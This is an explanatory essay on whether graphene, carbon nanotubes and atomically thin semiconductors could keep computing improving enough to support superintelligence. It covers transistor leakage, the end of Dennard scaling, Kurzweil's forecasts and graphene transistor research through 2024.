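# Whether graphene and other post-silicon materials can sustain computing progress long enough to support superintelligence

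## How chips get better, and what the question asks

Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is the best known of the post-silicon materials, which researchers have proposed to replace silicon in the part of a transistor that carries current. The other main candidates are carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of graphene rolled into cylinders, and semiconductors one to three atoms thick. Nearly every computer chip since the 1960s has used silicon, and engineers have improved those chips largely by shrinking their transistors. This shrinking must eventually end because a transistor can't be smaller than the atoms it is made of.

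Some forecasters, most prominently the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect new materials to take over at that point and carry computing to superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. That expectation combines three separate questions. Physics determines how far hardware can go, while manufacturing mostly determines when a new material could be ready. The third question is how much AI depends on either, and progress on graphene doesn't answer it.

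### How a transistor switches

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current runs between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. The gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulator. With no voltage on the gate, an energy barrier keeps nearly all the electrons in the source out of the channel. A positive voltage on the gate lowers the barrier, so electrons flow into the channel and the switch turns on. The gate voltage at which this happens is the threshold voltage.

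That is an n-type transistor, in which electrons carry the current. In a p-type transistor, the current is carried by holes, which are missing electrons that behave like positive charges, and the transistor turns on when the gate voltage is low. CMOS, the standard way of building logic, pairs the two types. In the simplest CMOS circuit, a p-type transistor connects the output to the power supply, an n-type transistor connects the output to ground, and both gates share one input. A high input turns the n-type on and the p-type off, so the output drops to zero. A low input does the reverse. One of the pair is off in either case, so there is no open path from supply to ground, and the circuit uses much power only when it switches. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, puts the power saving at roughly tenfold over the n-type-only chips that CMOS replaced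 in the 1980s.

All of this relies on transistors blocking current when they are off, which depends on the material. Electrons in a semiconductor cannot have energies within a certain range, called the band gap, and in the off state this range blocks electrons in the source. Hu's *Modern Semiconductor Devices for Integrated Circuits* lists silicon's gap as 1.12 electronvolts. The typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.026 electronvolts, so heat alone pushes very few electrons across. Graphene has no band gap, so current can flow through it at any gate voltage.

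Engineers express the difference as the on/off ratio, which is the current when the switch is on divided by the leakage when it is off. Silicon CMOS commonly exceeds 10 million. *Experimental review of graphene* (2011) cites an industry roadmap target of about 10,000 for logic, and gives less than 10 as typical for a graphene transistor. Press coverage of new materials tends to focus instead on mobility, which is how fast charge moves through a material for a given electric field. Higher mobility means more current at the same voltage and therefore a faster switch, but it doesn't help the switch turn off.

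Why does a little leakage matter? Because of how many switches there are. Nvidia's Rubin, a chip for AI data centres, has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Take a smaller chip with a hundred billion switches in the off state, and suppose, as round numbers for illustration, that each passes 10 microamps when on and that the chip runs at 0.7 volts:

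| On/off ratio | Leakage per switch | Leakage of the whole chip | Power lost doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 picoamp | 0.1 amps | 0.07 watts |
| 10,000 | 1 nanoamp | 100 amps | 70 watts |
| 10 | 1 microamp | 100,000 amps | 70,000 watts |

Silicon transistors also leak current. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) multiply a published leakage of 10 nanoamps per transistor by the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, an earlier data-centre chip. The result is 520 watts, close to the most the chip can safely dissipate. Real chips leak far less than this calculation suggests (one 2014 measurement they cite put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy), but only because designers work hard to limit it.

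### Moore, Dennard and Koomey

"Moore's law" originally described growth in the number of components on the most economical chip, though people now use the term for almost any kind of progress in computing. Gordon Moore was running research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he noticed that this number was doubling every year. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, extrapolated from 50 components to 65,000 by 1975. He also judged silicon "likely to remain the basic material", partly because of the technology that had already grown up around it, a head start that every challenger since has faced.

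Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) separated the growth into its causes. Components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Bigger chips explained a factor of 20, finer lines a factor of 32, and cleverer circuits and devices the remaining factor of about 100. Moore expected the gains from cleverer design to run out first, so he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Neither the figures nor the forecast concerns speed. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) point out in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that Moore never made the popular claim that performance doubles every 18 months.

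Speed came from Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out the effect of dividing every dimension and voltage of a transistor by the same factor, S. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by a factor of S and voltage squared by S², so the energy falls by S³. The transistor can also switch S times as often, so its power falls by S². Its area falls by S² too, so power per square millimetre doesn't change. The University of Notre Dame's *CMOS VLSI Design* sets out this result line by line. With S at 1.4, the same area of silicon holds twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and uses the same power.

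Chipmakers never followed the recipe exactly. They held the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s and raised clock speeds more than the recipe allowed, and Horowitz and colleagues found that power density rose thirtyfold as a result. The recipe finally failed because one voltage does not shrink with the transistor. Electrons in the source have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to clear the barrier. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so a conventional transistor needs at least (kT/q) ln 10 of gate voltage for each tenfold change in current, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of the electron. This is about 60 millivolts at room temperature, so cutting the threshold voltage of an ideal transistor by 120 millivolts multiplies its leakage by a hundred.

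That formula doesn't depend on the transistor's size or channel material, so replacing silicon leaves the 60-millivolt limit unchanged. Avoiding the limit requires a different switching mechanism, such as quantum tunnelling, which *Computational Design of Two-Dimensional MoSi2N4 Family Field-Effect Transistor for Future Ångström-Scale CMOS* (2025) mentions as an exception.

Engineers anticipated this problem. In *Getting Gigascale Chips* (ACM Queue, 2003), Shekhar Borkar of Intel compared transistors to faulty light switches that pass some current even when off, and warned that the industry was doubling their number every two years. He put leakage at close to half of total power, the point at which lowering the supply voltage further stops making sense. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006), Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that shrinking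 transistors at a fixed voltage quadruples power density in two generations.

The date of the breakdown depends on the measure used. Koomey's data show efficiency gains slowing from about 2000. Semiconductor Engineering's *FinFET Scaling Reaches Thermal Limit* gives 2005, when threshold voltages flattened, while The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives 2007, when clock speeds stopped rising. Transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous, and designers used the extra ones for parallel processors. Borkar's ACM Queue article estimates that doubling the logic in one processor raises performance by about 40%, while adding a second processor raises it by 70 to 80%. Parallel processors turned out to suit neural networks very well, because the networks' arithmetic splits easily across thousands of units.

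Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes the growth in how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy. For AI the usual measure is FLOP per joule, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. Koomey (2016), in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reexamined the same data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000, which he attributed to the end of Dennard scaling. Ho and colleagues use 1.5 years for the period up to 2000 and 2.7 years since. Over a decade, their earlier rate multiplies efficiency by about 100 and their later one by about 13. AI chips have recently improved faster than the general trend, at roughly 40% a year, or a doubling about every two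 years, according to *AI energy use*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI.

Koomey's series begins with vacuum tubes, and efficiency was already doubling every 1.35 years before transistorised computers took over. The trend continued after transistors replaced tubes, which gives some support to the expectation that it could continue with a successor to silicon. But transistors used much less power than tubes from the start of that changeover, while a new material would have to outperform silicon technology that has been refined for more than sixty years.

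### Better chips, more chips, longer runs

AI developers care about the total number of operations they can run, above all for training a model. They can raise that total by using more chips, running them for longer, or using better chips, which is the only option that could require a new material.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. No transistor trend is close to that rate. In a separate analysis of the period since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that chip speed grew 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and the length of training 1.53 times. Because these factors multiply, their contributions can be compared fairly using logarithms, which attribute about 27% of the growth to faster chips, about 41% to more chips and about 33% to longer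 training.

A rough check using spending gives a similar answer. Since 2023, AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold, close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs that Epoch AI reports. In logarithms again, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute. The periods don't match exactly, so the agreement is only approximate. Even that quarter overstates the contribution of better transistors, because it includes improvements in chip design. Specialised chips use less of their circuitry for control and more for arithmetic, whatever material the transistor channels are made of.

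The other two sources, longer training runs and more chips, also have limits. A very long training run isn't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that the economic limit is about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. Adding more chips takes money, factories and electricity, and the largest AI data centres are already approaching a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. Better chips ease those limits because they do more computation per dollar and per watt, so they could matter more as the other two sources become more constrained.

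### Faster thinking and better thinking

Suppose the hardware does keep improving. What does AI get out of it?

A model run on a chip ten times as fast gives the same answers in a tenth of the time. A machine that did a year of competent research in five weeks would change the world, even if it were no cleverer than the researchers it copied. But a faster chip doesn't let the model solve problems that are beyond its ability, just as a dog that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still think like a dog. Superintelligence requires exceeding the best human minds, and it isn't obvious that speed alone would achieve that.

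Developers can also use the extra computing to train a different model that solves problems the old one couldn't solve in any amount of time. That is what better thinking means here. The line between faster and better thinking blurs in practice, because a fast system can find better answers to some problems by trying many approaches, checking them and keeping the best. Experiments will have to show how far this goes.

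### The argument in five claims

The case for graphene or some other material as the road to superintelligence needs all of these to be true:

1. AI needs ever more computing.
2. More computing requires better chips.
3. Silicon will stop improving.
4. A new material will arrive in time.
5. That material has enough room to improve before it meets its own limit.

Someone who thinks each claim is 80% likely, and independent of the others, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance of being right. This doesn't make superintelligence equally unlikely, because some of the claims could be false in ways that make the new material unnecessary. Superintelligence could arrive without it if AI can manage without more computing or better chips, or if silicon keeps improving. A late or limited material is an obstacle only if AI needs it.

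Epoch AI describes scale as the dominant driver of AI progress, with more compute, power and data consistently leading to better performance. This record supports the view that superintelligence will need ever more computing, but doesn't prove it. If better methods can get there on roughly the hardware that exists, future improvements in transistors would affect the price of electronics, but superintelligence wouldn't depend on them.

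Perhaps AI can get the computing power it needs without better chips. If chip speed stopped improving but the other growth trends since 2018 continued, more chips and longer runs would still multiply training compute by about 2.6 a year, or by 1.7 once runs stopped getting longer. Growth would be slower and costs would rise faster, but growth would continue until money or electricity ran short.

The claim that silicon will stop improving is ambiguous, because silicon chips have already stopped improving in clock speed but are still improving in other ways. UT Austin's *Graphene and Beyond* says it is pretty much impossible, with current methods, to etch features smaller than about 3 nanometres. *Is Moore's law dead?*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, agrees that shrinking is getting harder and more expensive, but lists finer lithography, new transistor shapes and stacked layers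 of transistors as ways to continue. It also mentions graphene as a material under investigation. If stacking and redesign keep silicon improving for another twenty years, progress won't depend on a new material during that time.

"In time" means before silicon's gains run out. By then, factories must be able to make hundreds of billions of the new transistors on one chip, nearly all of them working, at a price customers will pay, so a working transistor in a laboratory isn't enough. If the new material isn't ready, chip performance will plateau until it is, and AI progress will have to come from more chips, longer training runs and better methods.

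Even a new material that arrives on schedule might not sustain progress for long. The 60-millivolt rule applies to any conventional transistor, and no choice of material can lower the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If silicon is already near the limits that all conventional chips share, its successor would allow only a few more doublings before reaching those same limits.

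## Kurzweil's forecast that new materials would take over from silicon

The idea that a successor will be ready when silicon reaches its limits comes mainly from Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, after inflation, for each of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes. Performance per dollar rose exponentially through all of them, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

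Each technology follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the method nears its limit. A chain of these curves, each higher than the last, can look like a single exponential. The chain continues only if a successor is ready each time. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expects one because research money moves to whatever might replace a maturing technology, and the replacement has usually found a niche already. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By then transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and computer makers adopted them.

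In the essay, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He predicted that the sixth computing technology would be three-dimensional molecular computing, because chips, unlike the brain, were flat. His first example was carbon nanotubes, followed by three-dimensional silicon chips and computing with light, crystals, DNA and quantum effects. Four years later he still called nanotubes the best bet, and estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry could be up to a hundred million times as powerful as a human brain. Graphene, which physicists isolated only in 2004, appeared on such lists later.

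### A model with no ceiling in it

Kurzweil's mathematical model behind the chart assumes that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better computers help engineers learn faster, so W grows at a rate proportional to V. That gives dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then assumes that spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

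The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines has this shape. If C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y, then

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

This gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion per second in 2000.

None of these equations contains a limit. The simplest way to add one is dV/dt = kV(1 − V/L), where L is the ceiling, and the solution is an S-curve. Growth is only 0.1% slower than with no ceiling when V is a thousandth of L, and only 10% slower when V is a tenth of L. We can therefore infer very little about how far away the ceiling is from a long run of data on an exponential curve. Kurzweil argues that the next technology will raise L in time, but that is a claim about engineering that the model can't support.

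### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing late in 2023, the year he gave, though elsewhere in the essay he expected personal computers to reach that level around 2020. In the book he used 10^16 and read 2025 off the trend. He thought idle computers on the internet and specialised circuits, such as those that draw images for video games, could bring the date forward to about 2020.

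The circuits that draw video games are graphics processors, and their descendants now run much of the world's AI, so they make a fair test. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card, in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, though shops have often charged more. Its speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number, because shorter numbers need less circuitry. With 32-bit numbers, Nvidia rates the card at 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second. Dividing by 1.999 gives 5.2 × 10^13 per $1,000, and 2 × 10^16 is about 380 times that. The other formats work the same way:

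| Number format | Operations per second | Per $1,000 | Shortfall against 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.05 × 10^14 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 380 times |
| 8-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 48 times |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 8.4 × 10^14 | 24 times |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.4 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 12 times |

The last row applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. The 32-bit row is too strict a comparison, because Kurzweil assumed that after 2000 most calculations would be of the kind that neural networks perform, at a hundredth of the usual cost or less. The 4-bit row is at the generous end, because the blogger SelfAwarePatterns guesses in the comments under *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) that a synapse stores anything from 4 bits to several bytes.

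Two corrections to this comparison roughly cancel out. Kurzweil's dollars are adjusted for inflation, and US prices have risen by about 80% since 2001, so his $1,000 would now buy nearly the whole card. But chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while Kurzweil counts one calculation per connection.

So the card falls short by a factor of 24 on the 4-bit row, or 12 with the book's lower figure for the brain. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has lately grown 1.49-fold a year. At that rate, closing a 24-fold gap would take eight years, which would make the forecast about a decade late. Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected in the book that one would reach 10^16 early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

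An error of a decade is reasonable for a forecast made in 2001. Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, but the acceleration Kurzweil predicted didn't happen. Starting from his figure for 2000, the 32-bit row implies a doubling about every 21 months, while his curve now requires one every 11 months. The slower rate also undermines his claim that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter. He calculated that a thousandfold underestimate would add a delay of only about eight years, but at the slower rate of 1.49-fold a year, the delay would be seventeen years.

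All of the improvement came from silicon integrated circuits, the fifth technology on Kurzweil's list. The RTX 5090 is a flat piece of silicon with 92 billion transistors. Part of its advantage has little to do with transistors, because the same chip runs sixteen times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers. Kurzweil (2007) expected a nanotube-based circuit to reach the market the following year, but nanotube logic is still experimental. He was partly right that circuits would become three-dimensional, since manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, but those layers are silicon.

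### Where 2045 comes from

The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for technological change so fast and profound that it ruptures human history. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045 as its date. He forecasts that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world will spend a billion times that sum, $10^12, on computing each year, so each year's new hardware will add 10^26 calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil doesn't count this as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's new hardware will have a billion times that capacity. Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date in a later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

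AI Impacts finds no clear reason for choosing a billion, since the events of the early 2030s ought to be disruptive enough. The growth rate is a bigger problem, because going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about fourteen years requires performance per dollar to more than quadruple every year. At 1.49-fold a year, the same increase would take 52 years, which moves the date to the 2080s. Hardly anyone expects silicon transistors to supply nine more orders of magnitude, so this part of the forecast most needs a successor to silicon.

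Kurzweil didn't think hardware was enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, on a schedule that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed.

### The successor levels off too

If every technology follows an S-curve, graphene or nanotubes would improve slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and the important question is how far above silicon they would level off. SelfAwarePatterns, which names graphene as an example, complains that predictions about the pace of progress after Moore's law rest "more on faith than science or engineering".

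Kurzweil had already answered the broader objection that no exponential lasts forever, usually illustrated by rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. He agreed that computing has limits too, but put them many orders of magnitude above present machines and didn't expect to approach them until late this century. Since he accepts that growth must end eventually, a critic has to say how far away the limits are and when progress will reach them.

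If a new material can improve computing per dollar by a factor R before it levels off, and computing per dollar grows by a factor g each year, the material can sustain that growth for ln R / ln g years. At 1.49-fold a year, a tenfold improvement takes less than six years and a thousandfold improvement takes about 17. At the yearly doubling that Kurzweil saw in 2001, the thousandfold improvement would take less than ten. Faster growth provides more computing sooner, but it also means the world needs another material sooner.

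Progress can also stop well before it reaches any physical limit. SelfAwarePatterns compares computing with transport, which improved dramatically for decades and then levelled off in the late 1960s. One contributor to *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a LessWrong forum discussion, points out that the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976 and that the Blackbird spy plane and Concorde have both been retired without faster replacements. Faster aircraft are physically possible, but they cost too much for what they offer. The same could happen to a transistor material that works well but costs ten times as much as silicon.

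A reader of the blog replied that people now work, shop and meet without leaving home, so they need less transport. This is a reasonable point about what people want, but aircraft did not get any faster as a result. Similarly, computer users could get what they want in other ways while chips stay roughly as they are.

### Does the past record predict another successor?

Moving through the five technologies took four changeovers, and all four succeeded. When nothing else is known, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 5/6, or about 83%. Quite a lot else is known in this case, so the figure is not a good reason for optimism.

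Kurzweil chose computing after its series of successes had already happened. Someone charting aircraft speeds in 1965, from biplanes to supersonic jets, could have drawn a similar series and would have been wrong to expect it to continue for the next sixty years.

The four changeovers also differ from the one that graphene would require. Relays, tubes and transistors were new kinds of switch. Integrated circuits kept the transistor, but many could be made at once on one piece of material. Putting graphene or nanotubes in the channel would keep the transistor but change what it is made of, which none of the four changeovers did.

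The closest precedent is manufacturers' move from germanium to silicon in the era of separate transistors. Germanium has well over twice silicon's mobility, but manufacturers switched because silicon's wider band gap reduces leakage and its natural oxide is an excellent insulator. This bodes badly for graphene, whose main advantage is mobility and which has no band gap.

Kurzweil's account allows for failures like this. His life cycle of a technology includes a stage of "false pretenders", newcomers that have real advantages but lack some essential quality of the technology they are meant to replace. Cassette tapes were smaller than vinyl records and could be recorded over, but they lacked random access, and the compact disc finally displaced vinyl. Graphene fits the description well. If graphene fails, Kurzweil can still say that another material will replace silicon.

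Kurzweil defends this forecast by comparing computing to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is predictable. Likewise, he argues, nobody can say which project will succeed, but computing as a whole will advance. A gas is predictable because it has a vast number of molecules, whose individual differences average out. But there are only a few serious candidates to replace silicon in the channel, and they share many obstacles, including the 60-millivolt rule and the need to compete with silicon on price. When one candidate fails for a shared reason, the others become less likely to succeed.

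Kurzweil's pattern suggests that if silicon is close to its end, its successor should already be earning money in some smaller market for logic, as transistors did in radios. None of the three main candidates is. Either silicon has longer left than he thought, or its successor is arriving later than the pattern predicts.

### How many more orders of magnitude?

Superintelligence may not need anything like the growth that Kurzweil forecast. In the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski says he thinks the fear of superintelligence is misguided. He lists six premises behind that fear, and the fourth is that computers can still get smaller and faster. He takes this to require only that hardware could in principle improve by "several more orders of magnitude". He accepts that physics leaves room for decades more of doubling, and objects to other premises,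 such as the idea that an AI could redesign itself over and over.

Cegłowski's premise requires three orders of magnitude of improvement, or about ten doublings, while Kurzweil's forecast requires thirty doublings between the early 2030s and 2045. Cegłowski also sets no deadline, so a material that arrived in 2060 and allowed a thousandfold improvement would satisfy his premise but come too late for Kurzweil's forecast.

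Cegłowski is talking about better hardware, but more chips and longer training runs also add to total computing. If training compute kept growing at its recent rate for six years, it would grow about 15,000-fold, or slightly more than four orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how much more computing superintelligence would take, so a new material with room for ten doublings might provide far more than needed or level off just short.

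## Graphene transistors

Graphite, the soft carbon in pencils, is a stack of graphene sheets. In 2004 Andre Geim's group at the University of Manchester peeled single sheets off graphite with sticky tape. Castro Neto (2010) recalls in *The carbon new age* that physicists regarded the discovery with some distrust at first because they believed such a crystal could not exist. In 2005 Geim's group and Philip Kim's at Columbia University measured how graphene's electrons respond to a magnetic field and found that they behaved as if they had no mass. Interest in graphene then grew rapidly.

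Graphene came at a good time for the chip industry, which then expected CMOS transistors to stop shrinking around 2022, according to its roadmap. Carbon also looked like a natural successor to silicon, because the industry had already moved up one row of the periodic table, from germanium to silicon, and carbon is in the next row up. Castro Neto makes this argument and adds that graphite costs about $2 a kilogram, against $10 for silicon. But raw material accounts for hardly any of a chip's cost, and the periodic table is a poor guide to graphene. Among crystals with the same structure, the band gap widens going up the column, from 0.66 electronvolts in germanium to 1.12 in silicon and about 5.5 in diamond, but graphene's atoms are arranged differently and its band gap is zero.

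### Why graphene has fast electrons and no band gap

In silicon, an electron's energy rises roughly with the square of its momentum: E = p²/2m*. Here m* is the effective mass, which measures how hard it is to accelerate the electron inside the crystal. Castro Neto gives a different relation for graphene:

E = ±v|p|

The speed v is about a 300th of the speed of light, or 1,000 kilometres per second. Massless particles obey the same equation, with the speed of light in place of v. So an electron in graphene moves at v however little energy it has, while an electron in silicon has to build up speed. Graphene's structure also makes it hard for an electron to bounce straight back off an obstacle, which increases mobility.

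The plus sign gives an upper band of energies, which is normally empty, and the minus sign gives a lower band, which is normally full. Both formulas give zero energy at zero momentum, so the bands touch, with no forbidden range between them. The gate can change whether electrons in the upper band or holes in the lower one carry the current, but it can't stop the current altogether.

The bands touch because of a symmetry. Graphene's honeycomb consists of two interlocking triangular lattices, and both contain identical carbon atoms in identical surroundings. If something makes the two lattices different, the relation becomes

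E = ±√(v²p² + Δ²)

and a gap of 2Δ opens. The electrons also acquire an effective mass of Δ/v², so graphene has to give up some of its advantage to become a semiconductor. In principle the price is low. A gap of 0.4 electronvolts implies a mass about 3% of a free electron's, while the figure for silicon is about 26%. The difficulty is making the gap without damaging the crystal.

*Experimental review of graphene* gives 0.4 electronvolts as the gap that could provide graphene logic with an on/off ratio of 10,000. At graphene's typical ratio, the earlier example of a chip with a hundred billion switches wastes 70,000 watts, so a gigawatt data centre could power only about 14,000 such chips, even idle. The higher ratio cuts the waste to 70 watts. Designers could use silicon switches to cut the power to idle parts of the chip, but that wouldn't help the parts in use, because a working CMOS circuit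 always has some transistors off, and these would still leak current.

Leakage also weakens the signals. In a CMOS pair, the output should reach the full supply voltage when one transistor is on and the other is off. If the off transistor has only ten times the resistance of the on transistor, the output reaches about 91% of the supply voltage. This weaker signal turns off the next gate's transistors less completely. Silicon gates correct such errors because a small change at the input produces a large change at the output, but gapless graphene gates amplify changes poorly.

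### IBM's radio transistors

Graphene transistors looked better suited to radio circuits, which don't need them to turn off completely. Lemme (2009), in *Current Status of Graphene Transistors*, considered the lack of a band gap a severe shortcoming for logic but saw promise in analogue radio. IBM researchers had already reported a cut-off frequency of 26 gigahertz in *Operation of Graphene Transistors at GHz Frequencies* (2008), and they reached 100 gigahertz in 2010.

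Lin, Dimitrakopoulos and colleagues (2010) described the work behind that record in *100 GHz Transistors from Wafer Scale Epitaxial Graphene*. They heated a two-inch wafer of silicon carbide to 1,450°C. Silicon evaporated from the surface, and the carbon left behind formed graphene. Their best transistor had a gate 240 nanometres long, and they said the best silicon transistors with gates of that length reached about 40 gigahertz. Yu-Ming Lin told MIT Technology Review (2010) that the new transistors were "already 2.5 times better than silicon", and the magazine described graphene as a potential replacement for silicon in high-speed processors.

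In 2011 IBM reached a cut-off frequency of 155 gigahertz with a 40-nanometre gate. It grew the graphene on copper film and moved it onto diamond-like carbon, a method closer to normal chip manufacturing. The device physicist Frank Schwierz, quoted in Johnson's *Graphene's Use in RF transistors Gets a Boost*, found the approach very interesting but was cautious about calling it a breakthrough. The gate was a sixth as long as in 2010, yet the cut-off frequency rose by only about half. The two transistors used different graphene on different surfaces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gate length, but it does show how much performance depends on the quality of the material.

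The 100 gigahertz reported for IBM's record 2010 graphene transistor is its cut-off frequency, not a clock speed. At the cut-off frequency, current gain falls to one, so a small alternating current into the gate produces an output current of the same size. Gain is inversely proportional to frequency, so the transistor multiplied current tenfold at 10 gigahertz. A useful amplifier must also put out more power than it takes in, and this transistor did so only up to about 10 gigahertz. A version with a longer gate had a cut-off frequency of only 53 gigahertz but could amplify power up to 14 gigahertz.

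A low on/off ratio does little harm in an amplifier, because a steady current flows all the time and the signal is a small variation in that current. A logic gate, however, has to switch between fully on and fully off and charge the wires and gates that follow it. It also has to sharpen the signal, which works best if the current levels off as the voltage across the transistor rises. Lin and colleagues saw no clear levelling-off up to 2 volts, which they attributed to graphene's lack of a band gap.

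Silicon gives the best evidence that a transistor's cut-off frequency and a processor's clock speed are different. By 2010 the short-gate transistors in ordinary chips already had cut-off frequencies of several hundred gigahertz, yet processors ran at 3 or 4 gigahertz. A signal has to pass through a chain of gates in each clock cycle, and heat stopped designers from raising the clock speed further. A transistor with a higher cut-off frequency solves neither problem unless it also uses less energy each time it switches.

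Within a year, Lin himself said in an interview reported by Hardwidge (2011), in *IBM*, that graphene "as it is" would not replace silicon in digital computing, and suggested hybrid chips in which graphene handled the radio circuits. Another group's 300-gigahertz transistor had by then prompted predictions of terahertz (1,000-gigahertz) processors. Intel's Mike Mayberry added that the industry had so much experience with silicon that it had no plans to abandon it as the base for chips.

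### Turning graphene into a semiconductor

One way to open a gap is to cut graphene into narrow ribbons. An electron behaves as a wave, and a ribbon allows only waves that fit across its width, which rules out the zero-momentum state where the bands touch. For ribbons with suitable edges, a simple estimate of the gap is 1.5 electronvolts divided by the width in nanometres. A gap of 0.4 electronvolts therefore requires a ribbon less than 4 nanometres wide. *Emerging 2D Materials for Beyond von Neumann Computing* (Banad, 2026) describes computer simulations consistent with this estimate, in which ribbons 1 to 3 nanometres wide have gaps similar to that of indium gallium arsenide, a semiconductor used in fast radio chips, and keep some mobility advantage over silicon.

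Those widths are at or below the 3-nanometre limit of current etching methods, and the edges would have to be nearly perfect. According to Banad, edge roughness of 0.5 nanometres, about the width of two carbon hexagons, can cut the on-current by tens of percent and also makes threshold voltages vary enough to cause trouble in large arrays. By the estimate above, a ribbon 2 nanometres wide has a gap of 0.75 electronvolts, while one 2.5 nanometres wide has a gap of 0.6. Leakage depends exponentially on roughly half the gap, so the wider ribbon would leak nearly twenty times as much. Chemists can avoid rough edges by assembling ribbons from small molecules, but then they must place billions of loose ribbons in the right positions.

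Two stacked layers of graphene avoid the problem of edges. An electric field across the stack gives the upper layer a different energy from the lower one, which breaks the symmetry and opens a gap. In March 2010, IBM's Phaedon Avouris described a double-layer transistor that leaked 1% of its on-state current when off. APS News' *Researchers Pursue Advances in Electronics, Photonics* (2010) reports that this is about twenty times better than a single layer, but still not good enough for digital electronics. An on/off ratio of 100 would leave the example chip wasting 7,000 watts. The gap in double layers reaches only about a quarter of an electronvolt even in strong fields, so better manufacturing alone won't raise the ratio to 10,000. Stretching the sheet can also open a gap, but Castro Neto warns that a uniform stretch large enough to open one might tear the sheet.

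The most promising result so far came from graphene grown on silicon carbide. Researchers had been making transistors this way for years. *Epitaxial graphene transistors on SiC substrates* (2008) reports mobilities of up to 5,000 cm²/Vs, about ten times that of silicon technology, but describes the lack of a band gap as the greatest obstacle. The first carbon layer that forms on silicon carbide does have a band gap, because some of its atoms stay bonded to the crystal underneath and those bonds break the layer's symmetry. For a long time, however, this layer was too disordered to be useful because electrons could barely move through it.

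A group from Georgia Tech and Tianjin University, led by Walt de Heer, found a way to heat the crystal so that this layer forms in an orderly way on wide, flat terraces. In *Nature* in January 2024, the group reported a gap of 0.6 electronvolts and a room-temperature mobility above 5,000 cm²/Vs. That matches the best mobility in the 2008 transistors, which had no gap. If leakage again depends on half the gap, widening the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 electronvolts would cut leakage by a factor of about 50. The on/off ratio could then reach several hundred thousand, and the example chip would waste a watt or two. In theory, this solves the problem that had kept graphene out of logic.

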